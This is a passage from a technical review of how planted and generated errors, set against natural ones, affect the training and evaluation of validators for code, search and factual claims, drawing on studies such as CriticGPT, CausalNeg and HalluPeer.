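OpenAI's CriticGPT writes comments on code instead of giving a verdict. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT.

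Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. This difference doesn't cleanly measure how much skill failed to transfer, because the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch, which made the human critiques easier to beat. The natural set also favours human reviewers, because it contains only bugs that a contractor had already noticed and described clearly. It therefore can't show how CriticGPT performs on natural bugs that nobody caught.

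In a further experiment, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, people rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, the rating was that low only 6% of the time. Some reviewers may have been persuaded by wrong critiques, but the difference is large.

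Two comparisons on the natural bugs give better evidence of transfer. A version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training wrote less comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT and raised more spurious problems. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code also did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, as judged automatically by GPT-4. The contractors agreed more often about critiques when they had a known bug to refer to, so the inserted bugs probably helped partly by making the rankings more reliable.

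However, without an additional search step that produced longer critiques, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Here the blind-spot error arose in training, because the generator's mix of errors determined which ones the validator learned to ignore.

### Inserted and natural bugs in the same designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. It uses 42 designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each design has a correct version, a version with one inserted edit, and a version with a natural bug that a language model made while trying to write the design. Twelve language models reviewed the versions one at a time.

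The reviewers missed 9 of 504 inserted bugs and 28 of 504 natural ones, so TNR was 98.2% on the first and 94.4% on the second. A developer who tested only on inserted bugs would expect about a third as many misses as actually occur. FNR was 21% and 22%, as expected, since the correct versions were the same. Mahmud suggests that an inserted edit changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. All the natural bugs came from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, so the gap could differ for other models.

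The wider benchmark also shows how much a few wrong labels can distort results. Mahmud started with 120 designs labelled buggy that had failed a simulated test, and found that six of them failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for 59 of the reviewers' 118 apparent misses. Wrong labels on 5% of the negatives nearly doubled the miss rate, from 4.3% to 8.2%. They also made most reviewers seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned generator, when all of those misses came from three designs with correct logic that failed the test because of an explicit time delay.

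### Bugs made on purpose and by accident

Language models now insert bugs too, and sometimes label them. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from DebugBench, a set of bugs inserted by GPT-4, including a comment that reads "Here is the bug". More than half of DebugBench's buggy Python programs (832 of 1,414) could not be parsed. A validator could reject all of these without understanding what the program was supposed to do.

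Szalontai and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on 10,310 pairs of programs from coding contests, each matching a rejected submission with a similar accepted one by the same person. The model learned to insert a bug by writing a diff, which marks the lines to delete and insert, because models asked for the whole buggy program often returned the original unchanged. The researchers then discarded any version that passed all the tests. Thirteen models repaired a smaller share of the resulting 12,629 bugs than of those in older benchmarks, which suggests that the new bugs are harder to repair but not necessarily more realistic.

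In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that a coding agent made on purpose with bugs it made by accident. To get accidental bugs, they asked the agent to add a feature to existing software and kept the result if it broke a test. These semi-natural bugs had a mix of types close to that of bugs in human-written code. Most of the deliberate bugs were errors in tracking a program's state or in sharing data between its parts. The prompt included both kinds as suggestions, which probably explains part of the skew.

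The accidental bugs were less realistic in size than the deliberate ones. They averaged 4,376 tokens per change, compared with 435 for the deliberate bugs and 394 for a standard set of real bugs.

Sonwane and colleagues used the bugs to train models that repair code, so their results bear only indirectly on validators. A 32-billion-parameter model initially solved 49.9% of 500 real problems. More training on deliberate bugs left its score unchanged, while more training on accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. The same kind of training on accidental bugs lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 41.1% to 40.4%. The advantage of accidental bugs is therefore plausible but not well established.

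### Picking the shorter program

Validators can still learn shortcuts from natural bugs, and suitable examples can be scarce. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) studied Java errors that stop a running program, such as using an object that does not exist. They found only 170 suitable pairs of buggy and repaired code in four collections of real bugs. They gave these to a language model as examples, and it produced 4,275 more pairs. They ran a sample of 500 and confirmed that 84.2% were valid, though some of the others may also be valid.

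Shown the buggy and repaired versions of a real example, two models trained on the synthetic pairs picked the buggy one 70.4% and 74.8% of the time. Always picking the shorter version was right 84.7% of the time, because repairs usually add something, such as a check that the object exists. On the 36 pairs where the repair did not make the code longer, the trained models did no better than chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored above 94%, so the pairs contained evidence other than length.

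A validator is normally given only one version of the code, so the length rule doesn't help. On single pieces of real code, detectors had an AUROC of only about 55% to 64%, whether they were trained on synthetic or real examples. More realistic negatives might not help much, since the evidence for an error is often elsewhere in the program. One detector reached 83%, but only when its training data included synthetic bugs modelled on the real bugs in the test. Eslamloo and Roy treat this as leakage, much like the repeated peptides that distorted Percolator's estimates.

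### Convincing errors in the wrong proportions

Asking people whether synthetic bugs look natural may not be a reliable check of realism. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge 205 wrong answers from students and 196 from Claude Sonnet 4 without seeing the source of each. The annotators took 164 of the synthetic answers (83.7%) for human work. They also rated the synthetic errors as more plausible than the students' errors (4.27 versus 3.78 out of 5).

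The 83.7% is hard to interpret alone, because Keramati and colleagues do not report how often the annotators took students' answers for human work. If they called nearly everything human, they would have been fooled just as often. But the mix of errors was clearly different:

| Type of error | Students | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary, such as stopping one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
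| Misunderstood task or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused built-in function | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Other, including several errors at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Only one annotator classified each answer, so the exact shares are uncertain. Part of the difference arises because Claude was told to include exactly one logical error in each answer. That also helps explain the plausibility ratings, since answers with a single recognisable misconception rated higher on the scale, and real students' answers are often muddled.

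Suppose a validator rejected 95% of condition and boundary errors but 60% of other errors. These two types make up 68% of Claude's errors and 37% of the students'. The developer would measure a TNR of about 84% on the synthetic answers, but the validator would reject about 73% of the students' wrong answers.

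## Document search: classifiers that recognise generated text

Language models also write passages of ordinary text as negatives for training search systems. The cues that identify these passages as negatives are harder to see than a code comment that reads "Here is the bug", which a developer can easily delete. Research on document search provides unusually detailed evidence of how such cues affect a model during training.

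In document search, a candidate is a query paired with a passage, and it is positive if the passage is relevant to the query. A search model turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the query's. It can process millions of passages in advance because it handles them separately from the query. A *cross-encoder* reads the query and a passage together, which is slower but usually more accurate, so developers often use one to re-rank the top results. The cross-encoder is more like the validators in other fields than the search model is.

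### How a search model learns relevance

Each training example has a query, a relevant passage and several irrelevant ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, use the standard contrastive loss, called InfoNCE:

loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ)) ]

Here *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the query's similarity to the relevant passage and to an irrelevant one, and the sum covers all the irrelevant passages. The temperature τ, here 0.05, sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. With a single negative and a temperature of 1, the loss is the one Yu and colleagues used to train their reaction filter.

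Each negative also has a share of the total, and training pushes it away from the query in proportion to that share:

weight of a negative = exp(*s*⁻/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ))

Suppose the relevant passage has a similarity of 0.8 and two negatives have similarities of 0.7 and 0.3. The negatives' weights are about 12% and 0.004%, so the model learns almost nothing from the easier one.

### Relevant passages among the mined negatives

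Developers usually mine hard negatives by searching for the query and taking the top results that aren't labelled "relevant". But most relevant passages have no label. MS MARCO, a widely used set of search-engine questions, has 8.8 million passages but only 1.1 labelled positives per question. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MS MARCO's labellers looked at a few passages from one search system and picked the relevant ones. Mining then selects the unlabelled passages that look most like answers, and many of these supposed negatives do answer the question.

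Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, inspected top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and judged about 70% of them relevant or highly relevant. Used as negatives, those passages would be only about 30% pure. Search researchers call the relevant ones "false negatives", but they are unlabelled positives. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, give the example of a query about normal numbers for glaucoma. The labelled positive gives a normal eye pressure of 12 to 21 millimetres of mercury, and two of the "negatives" give nearly the same range, 10 to 21.

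These labels can make a search model much worse. Qu and colleagues scored their model by the rank of the first relevant passage, on a scale where 100 means it always comes first. Adding unfiltered mined negatives lowered the score from 33.3 to 26.0. When they kept only the passages that a cross-encoder confidently judged irrelevant, the score rose to 36.4. However, *Condenser* (2021) describes a search model with different initial training that improved with unfiltered mined negatives, possibly because it found better negatives.

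The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that language models can also do the filtering. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o mini flag possible unlabelled positives and GPT-4o confirm them. By the counts in their paper, 67% of MS MARCO training queries had at least one unlabelled positive, though the text gives 56%. The share was 6% for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Most affected queries had only one or two such passages among their negatives (about 25 per query in MS MARCO), so the share of wrong labels is much lower than the share of affected queries.

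Relabelling these passages as positives improved two search models by 0.7 and 1.4 points on nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that gives more credit for relevant passages nearer the top of the first ten results. A cross-encoder gained 0.8 points. Thakur and colleagues suggest that cross-encoders may be less sensitive to wrong labels, but this result is weak support for that because the gain falls between those of the two search models.

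### How well model labels match human ones

Choi and colleagues label mined negatives with Qwen3, an open language model. The model copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, or marks the passage as having no answer, and then ranks the extracts. If a mined negative's extract ranks above the labelled positive's, they relabel the passage as positive. If it ranks lower, they discard the passage as ambiguous. Only passages with no answer remain as negatives.

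To check the labels, two people judged 500 pairs, each made up of a query and a mined negative, without seeing the model's verdicts, and settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows the model's agreement with them and how it judged ten mined negatives per query on average.

| Size of Qwen3 model | Kappa with human labels | Made positive | Discarded | Kept as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
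| 8 billion parameters | 0.312 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 14 billion | 0.341 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 32 billion | 0.373 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

If the model and the people each called half the pairs relevant, a kappa of 0.373 would mean they agreed on about 69% of them. Thakur and colleagues got similar results on 670 pairs, with a kappa of 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for GPT-4o mini. Choi and colleagues drew their pairs from queries where the model had already found an unlabelled positive, so these pairs may be harder than average. They also do not report how often the two people agreed before discussion. Some of the disagreement with the model could therefore come from passages whose relevance is debatable.

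The choice of labelling model matters a great deal, because labels from a weak model can be worse than no labels. The smallest model labelled 30% of the mined negatives as clearly irrelevant, while the largest labelled 62%. A search model's nDCG@10 was 50.8 without these labels, 50.1 after training on the 8-billion-parameter model's labels, and 52.1 after training on the 32-billion-parameter model's labels.

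### Training on generated negatives

A developer can have a language model write irrelevant passages instead of searching for them, as *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* does with GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a small search model (0.6 billion parameters) on roughly 9,000 to 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The table shows nDCG@10. "Plain" negatives come from an ordinary prompt containing the query and the relevant passage, and CausalNeg is the researchers' own method.

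| Negatives used in training | MS MARCO (Chinese) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random passages | 66.48 | 54.49 | 76.70 | 53.56 |
| 15 mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Plain generated only | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 15 mined, 3 plain generated | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| CausalNeg: 15 mined, 3 generated | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

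Trained with generated negatives alone, the model scored 0.02 on Natural Questions, little better than putting the 100,000 test passages in random order. This is probably because every negative in training was machine-written. The model could bring its loss close to zero by separating queries from machine-written text, without having to tell one real passage from another. The test collection consists of real passages, so this did not help the model rank them.

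The plain mixture lowered the score on three of the four datasets. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a model trained with just three generated passages per query performed worse than one trained on random passages.

### Evidence for a source shortcut

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the Chinese MS MARCO data. They embedded 2,000 queries and their passages with an existing model and clustered the embeddings. About 24% of the generated passages fell into clusters that contained only generated passages. No other type of text formed clusters of its own. When the researchers generated the passages again, different queries were affected, so the cause was probably the generator and not the queries. A language model then compared the isolated passages with the other generated ones and classed 88.8% of the isolated passages as generic, encyclopedic text, compared with 63.8% of the others,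 which more often named a wrong person or date.

The clusters show that a cue exists, but not that the search model uses it. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues tracked the weights of the negatives during training on the mixture. A generated negative initially had slightly more weight than a mined one, but by the end its weight had fallen from 0.058 to 0.00004, a factor of about 1,400. The weight of a mined negative fell only about fivefold. The model soon rejected the generated passages easily, although they had initially seemed the harder negatives because they were more similar to the queries than the mined ones were.

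The weight could fall because the model had learned a shortcut or because it had learned to see why the passages were irrelevant. The second should have made the model better at search, but it did not improve on three of the datasets, so a shortcut is the more plausible explanation. However, the weights come from the one dataset where the mixture helped slightly, so Zhang and colleagues did not observe the weight collapsing and search getting worse on the same dataset.

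Zhang and colleagues also report that the generated negatives kept pushing the model in an unhelpful direction. A gradient is the change to the model that a training example would produce. Gradients from relevant and irrelevant passages normally oppose each other, because training moves relevant passages towards the query and irrelevant ones away from it. For generated negatives, this opposition weakened from −0.73 to −0.24, on a scale where −1 is exactly opposite and 0 is unrelated. Their gradients also grew from 0.91 to 1.42 times the size of those from mined negatives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the generated passages taught the model to recognise their source.

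This last result is hard to reconcile with the loss, which scales each negative's gradient by its weight. A generated negative ended with less than a two-hundredth of the weight of a mined one, so its gradient should normally have been far smaller too. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they computed the gradient sizes. If they left out the weights, the late gradients would have had little effect on the model, and most of the harm must have come earlier.

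A developer could test for a cue more directly by training a simple classifier on passages without their queries. Relevance depends on the query, so a classifier that can still pick out the generated negatives must be using something else. Yu and colleagues' classifier, which used only molecular descriptors, was a similar test for reactions.

### Breaking one requirement

CausalNeg tries to produce better negatives and also to stop the model from exploiting whatever cues remain. It treats a passage as relevant only if it meets every requirement implied by the query. For a query about when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance, the passage has to be about the Pledge, concern its adoption and give the date. The method has four steps:

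1. A language model lists the requirements and explains how the relevant passage meets them.
2. It chooses one requirement to break. It might change the subject (when Congress adopted the national anthem), move to a neighbouring question (who wrote the Pledge), or change a condition such as the date (when Congress added the words "under God").
3. It writes the new passage, preferably by rewriting a mined negative and keeping that passage's style and flaws. It also records which requirement the passage breaks.
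4. During training, an extra penalty discourages the search model from giving generated and mined negatives different scores.

For the penalty, Zhang and colleagues convert the similarities of all 18 negatives into shares that add up to 1. Let *G* be the combined share of the three generated negatives, and *H* the entropy of the split among those three, which is a measure of how even it is:

penalty = (*G* − 3/18)² − *H*

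The squared term, rather than the entropy term, brings the two sources of negatives closer together. It is zero when the generated negatives have their proportionate share, one sixth. As written, the entropy term pushes the generated negatives toward the same score, because entropy is highest when all three have the same share and therefore the same similarity to the query. Zhang and colleagues say instead that it spreads them over a range of scores.

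Clustering was much worse at telling the new passages apart, and only 3% fell in clusters of their own. In a separate comparison early in training, a plain generated negative had 0.8% of a mined negative's weight, while one from CausalNeg had 80%. With CausalNeg, nDCG@10 averaged over the four datasets was 1.9 points higher than with mined negatives alone and 3.5 points higher than with the plain mixture.

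To separate the two parts of the method, Zhang and colleagues ran it on TriviaQA with one part missing. Mined negatives alone scored 56.75.

| Generated negatives added to the mined ones | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.16 | 57.11 |
| One requirement broken | 57.61 | 59.02 |

Either part alone undid the harm from plain negatives, but the model then scored less than a point higher than with only mined negatives, and a clear gain required both parts. These results come from one dataset, with one reported score per setting, and Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty's settings based on TriviaQA scores. Other settings scored as low as 57.69, barely better than no penalty.

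Better passages reduced the cue but did not remove it. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the improved negatives alone, the score rose to 34.58 on the Chinese data but stayed at 0.05 or below on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. A model may therefore still find a shortcut when the share of separate clusters is low.

### Stronger generators

A more capable generator might seem likely to write better negatives. Sinha (2025), in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, tested this with four language models, each of which wrote five negatives per query. Sinha trained a small search model on each set and tested it on ten datasets. In the latest version of the paper, average nDCG@10 was 36.6 with negatives mined by a neural model and 35.9 with negatives mined by word matching. All the generated sets did worse:

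| Generator | Parameters | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 24.7 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 29.0 |

Scores did not rise steadily with generator size, but the evidence is weak. Seven of Phi-4's ten scores are identical to those in the row for Phi-4 combined with word-matching negatives, which suggests a copying error. In the only comparison within one model family, the larger Qwen3 model scored slightly higher than the smaller one. There is clearer evidence that no generator matched mining, and that no mixture of generated and mined negatives had a higher average score than mined negatives alone.

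Sinha's generated passages were extremely similar to the relevant ones, and some may have been relevant themselves. Neither Sinha nor Zhang and colleagues had people check whether the generated negatives were irrelevant, so the share that were mislabelled is unknown.

Sinha's models did not collapse the way Zhang and colleagues' did. A probable reason is that Sinha's loss also treats as negatives the passages relevant to other queries in the same training batch, so every query had some real passages among its negatives. The loss that Zhang and colleagues give has none.

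### Lessons for validators of correctness

Source shortcuts are a risk outside search too. People wrote the valid Putnam proofs and language models wrote the invalid ones, so a validator could learn to judge by authorship. Such a validator could have a TNR near zero on natural errors written by people. CausalNeg makes the negatives look more natural but doesn't change the positives. A developer could also have the same language model rewrite the valid candidates, so that authorship matches across the labels, as it did with Kong and colleagues' repaired proofs. Another safeguard is to test on errors from a generator not used in training, as some researchers have done for factual claims.

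Unlabelled positives also carry over as a problem, as with the reaction products that no database lists. The cross-encoder improved after relabelling, which suggests that labelling mistakes matter even for a model that examines each candidate closely.

Other results depend more on the contrastive loss, which makes the negatives for one query compete for weight. How much the model learns from a generated passage therefore depends on the mined passages beside it. An ordinary classifier also learns little from negatives it already rejects confidently, but each negative's weight depends only on its own score. CausalNeg's penalty needs several negatives for the same query, which a validator's training data may not have. If the synthetic errors really are more obvious than the natural ones, the penalty could also be counterproductive, because it would train the validator to be less sure about clear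 mistakes. None of these experiments measures TNR at a fixed threshold, because a search model only has to rank passages for a given query.

The two tasks also need different negatives. CausalNeg's prompt forbids any passage that answers the query, even incorrectly, because a passage with a wrong date may still count as relevant to a question about the date. For a validator of factual claims, a fluent answer with the wrong date is the kind of hard negative a developer wants.

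## Factual claims and research papers: planted errors and errors that occurred

A fluent answer with a wrong date is a hallucination, the usual name for a plausible but unsupported statement by a language model. Tests of hallucination detectors may contain natural, semi-natural or synthetic errors, and Belikova and Rykov give examples of each:

- Natural: the makers of RAGTruth collected answers that models had based on retrieved documents, then labelled the hallucinations.
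- Elicited (semi-natural): the makers of HaluEval-Wild picked real user questions that were likely to trigger mistakes.
- Synthetic: the makers of FAVA-Bench inserted factual errors into text.

Belikova and Rykov warn against treating elicited errors as an unbiased sample, because they over-represent whatever failures the chosen conditions provoke.

They also distinguish whether a statement is true from whether a particular source supports it. A true statement can be unsupported if the source never mentions it. The validators below mostly check for support. They compare a claim with one paper, table or problem description, so an expert can settle most labels by reading a single document.

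### Errors written into peer reviews

Peer reviews contain many claims of this kind. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, altered reviews from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. A review claim is a negative if the paper under review contradicts it or does not support it. The method has three main steps:

1. Three language models split nine broad categories, such as wrong numbers and overgeneralisation, into narrower ones, and people merge those that overlap. The final list has 205 specific types, one of which is replacing the year of a citation.
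2. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, matches a sentence from a human-written review with a suitable type of error and rewrites the sentence to contain it.
3. The same model compares the two sentences and discards the new one if it means the same as the old one.

The last step does not compare the new sentence with the paper, so an edit that changes the meaning but happens to be true of the paper would still count as a hallucination. The unaltered reviews serve as positives, but they may also contain mistakes. To reduce that risk, Lin and colleagues kept only reviews that a model judged to agree with the meta-review, which summarises all the reviews of a paper.

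Training on these examples worked very well on test examples of the same kind. On reviews from NeurIPS 2024, Qwen3-32B's TNR rose from 61% to 85%, and the published figures imply that its FNR fell from about 36% to 4%. Four existing programs for detecting unsupported text classified only 51% or 52% of the reviews correctly, barely better than chance.

### Changing the model that writes the errors

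A detector could score well by recognising Qwen3's style rather than the errors themselves. To check for this, Lin and colleagues had two other models write the errors in new test sets and did not retrain the detectors. The table shows TNR for whole reviews.

| Model that wrote the errors | NeurIPS 2024 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, also used for training | 84.6% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 81.2% | 83.9% |
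| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.7% | 88.4% |

TNR fell by three or four points with Mistral's errors and did not fall with Llama's. Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector is not exploiting superficial features of the text. The results make it unlikely that the detector relies on a cue specific to Qwen3's writing, but they are weaker evidence against a cue that all three models share, because every altered review has a machine-written sentence among human-written ones.

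They are even weaker evidence against a shared blind spot. All three models worked from the same list of error types, which they had drawn up themselves. A type that Qwen3 proposed stayed on the list only if at least one of the other two had proposed something similar. The list was therefore likely to leave out errors that only Qwen3 proposed, and it never included errors that all three missed. All three models also made their errors by rewriting single sentences, so none of them produced a misunderstanding that runs through a whole review.

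Agreement between generators can therefore mislead developers. Suppose three generators test the proof validator from the earlier example. They produce slips and missing cases in ratios of 70:30, 60:40 and 50:50, but none produces a misapplied theorem, which the validator usually accepts. The measured TNRs would be 90.5%, 89% and 87.5%, which are close to one another but well above the true TNR of 73.5%.

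### Twenty real errors in 1,161 reviews

Natural errors provide a better test than planted ones. Two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers, without relying on any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20 of the reviews (1.7%). Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews. The tuned detectors had trained only on altered ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Flagged reviews per error found |
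|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 13.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untuned | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untuned | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 1.2 |

The false alarm rate (FNR) is per review, not per sentence. The tuned Qwen3-32B therefore flags 272 reviews, and someone has to read all of them to find the 20 with real errors.

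The tuned detector found all 20 errors, but the untuned model had already found 19, so this isn't strong evidence of transfer. The drop of 85 false alarms is a clearer gain, which means training on synthetic negatives mostly made the detector better at accepting valid reviews. A perfect score on 20 errors is also compatible with a true TNR as low as about 83%. Because these scores are for whole reviews, the detector may have flagged some of the 20 for the wrong sentence.

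The result does make a large blind spot unlikely, unless the two experts missed the same errors as the detector. If the detector could not recognise a type of error, it would still flag about 22% of reviews containing it by chance. If that type made up 18% of natural errors, and the detector caught everything else, it would have only about a 5% chance of flagging all 20.

The detector raised more false alarms on real reviews than in its synthetic test. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on ICLR reviews and tested it on altered and unaltered NeurIPS reviews. Their results imply an FNR of about 13%, compared with 22% on the real reviews. One possible reason is that the synthetic test's positives had passed the meta-review filter, while the real reviews had not. Some false alarms came from reviewers repeating an exaggerated claim from the paper.

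Some of the apparent false alarms might be errors that the experts overlooked, but probably not many. In a separate check, experts looked at 200 of the detector's flags from a larger set of reviews and confirmed 11. One reviewer had written that a system used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another that a method minimises a quantity it maximises. These look very much like the planted errors, but because the detector flagged them, they can't show what kinds of error it misses.

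Without any tuning, Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors but raised only three false alarms. Lin and colleagues suggest using the tuned detector as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. If Claude made the final decision, the screen would reduce computing costs, but Claude would still miss the three errors unless it judged them differently the second time.

### One detector on clean, injected and natural errors

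That study contains few natural errors. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has far more, from language models that turn planning problems into mathematics. Given a description of a delivery problem, for example, the model writes equations for the quantity to optimise and the rules to obey, then code to solve them. It might turn "exactly two" into "at most two". Such a mistake doesn't always change the final answer, so a correct answer is not a reliable basis for labelling an output error-free. For one of the language models in *OptArgus*, 31.1% of the outputs with the correct optimal value still contained an error.

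OptArgus sends each output to specialised checkers for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code, then combines their reports. Li and colleagues compared it with a single prompt that does all the checking at once. Both used the same language model on three sets:

| Set | Measure | Single prompt | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 484 expert-validated solutions | No error reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
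| Injected: 1,266 solutions with one planted error | First report names the right category, out of four | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Injected | First report names the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Natural: 6,292 expert-labelled outputs of 13 models | F1 for containing an error | 0.521 | 0.617 |

OptArgus did better on all three sets, so here the planted errors and the natural ones favour the same detector. But the scores for planted and natural errors can't be compared directly. F1 combines TNR with precision, and it depends on how common errors are. With *I* invalid and *V* valid outputs:

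F1 = 2 × TNR × *I* / (*I*(1 + TNR) + FNR × *V*)

OptArgus has an FNR of 14.7% on the clean set. The experts' category labels imply that between 1,126 and 2,464 of the natural outputs contain an error, depending on how many contain several kinds. If the FNR were the same on natural outputs, an F1 of 0.617 would mean a TNR of roughly 55% to 75%. On injected errors, TNR was at least 76.7%, because OptArgus has to report an error to name the right category. Natural errors therefore seem harder to catch, but this estimate is rough, and the natural TNR would be higher if valid model outputs cause more false alarms than the experts' reference solutions do.

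The natural errors also have a different mix of types. Only 4% of the experts' category labels are for mistakes in the objective, although 18 of the 83 types in Li and colleagues' classification are mistakes of this kind. A developer who planted equal numbers of each type would give these mistakes nearly six times their natural share. The study doesn't measure transfer, because both detectors use prompts and neither is trained on the injected errors.

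### Claims that are false only in combination

In many tests of factual claims, each planted error is one conspicuous change, such as a different number or a reversed trend. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Verification Fails* that a validator can catch these errors by checking only the most prominent part of a claim. A claim is valid only if every part is supported, but these tests can't distinguish a validator that checks every part from one that checks only the most prominent part.

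Suppose a trial report states that a drug helped 40 of 50 younger patients and 5 of 50 older ones. In the claim "The drug helped 40 of the 50 younger patients and most participants overall", the first part is correct but the second is false. To see the error, a reader has to add the two groups together and find that the drug helped only 45 of 100 people.

To make claims like this, Liu and colleagues start with a true claim and its evidence, and have GPT-5-mini build a chain of reasoning in three layers. The first layer has five facts stated directly in the evidence. The second has three relationships, each combining at least two facts, and the third has three conclusions, each combining at least two relationships. The model then corrupts one relationship or conclusion, for example by overgeneralising, and carries the change through to the final claim, while the individual facts all remain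 correct.

They tested eight commercial models on claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For every model on every set, TNR was between 2.0 and 26.7 points lower on the new claims than on the standard negatives. The table shows the chart results for four of the models.

| Model | FNR | TNR, standard errors | TNR, errors in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 24.4% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
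| o4-mini | 21.1% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.4% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 92.5% | 87.7% |

The two models that handled the new claims best also rejected nearly half of the valid ones. Further tests with Gemini on the clinical claims suggest that strictness explains much of this. Instructing Gemini to accept only fully supported claims raised both its TNR and its FNR, bringing its results closer to Claude's. No set of instructions improved both rates.

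A validator could accept these claims because it fails to find the relevant facts or because it fails to combine them. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the models different parts of the reasoning chain. Listing the relevant facts made no consistent difference. Adding the relationships between the facts helped on all three sets, and adding the conclusions brought TNR close to 100% on two. The models therefore seem to struggle mainly with combining the facts.

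The labels depend on one author, who checked every generated claim and discarded 39 of 242 about clinical trials (16%), 30 of 230 about tables (13%) and 33 of 213 about charts (15%). Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous and could be read broadly enough that the evidence neither supported nor clearly contradicted them. A few were accidentally true. The author could see which link GPT-5-mini had corrupted, which may have made doubtful claims easier to accept as false.

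A few remaining bad labels could explain a larger share of the drop for some models than for others. If 5% of the chart claims were actually valid, and the models otherwise caught the new errors as often as the standard ones, GPT-5.4's TNR would appear to fall by 2.4 points, half of its drop in the table. Gemini's would appear to fall by about 3 points, compared with a measured drop of 26.7.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the claims' wording could explain the result. Making standard errors longer and more formal did not make them harder to catch, and having Gemini rephrase GPT-5-mini's claims had no consistent effect. Rephrasing changes the style but keeps the error, so, like the change of generator in HalluPeer, it can help rule out a cue in the wording but not a blind spot.

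When Liu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on such claims, it rejected more claims of all kinds but did not get better at combining evidence. They give no figures for this experiment, and a larger model might respond differently. They also did not test any natural errors, so it is unclear how often real misreadings take this form.

### Errors that the planting model could not find

A whole research paper gives a validator far more to check than a single claim does. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 713 versions of machine-learning papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 identified a paper's main claims and edited passages to undermine one of them. The same model then tried to find the error in the altered paper, and Xi and colleagues discarded any error it found. After this and other filters, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained, and some of those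 were then removed because of technical problems.

Graduate-level researchers judged 53 of 59 errors from Gemini to be valid (90% purity) and 57 of 59 from GPT-5 (97%). The others mostly restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper.

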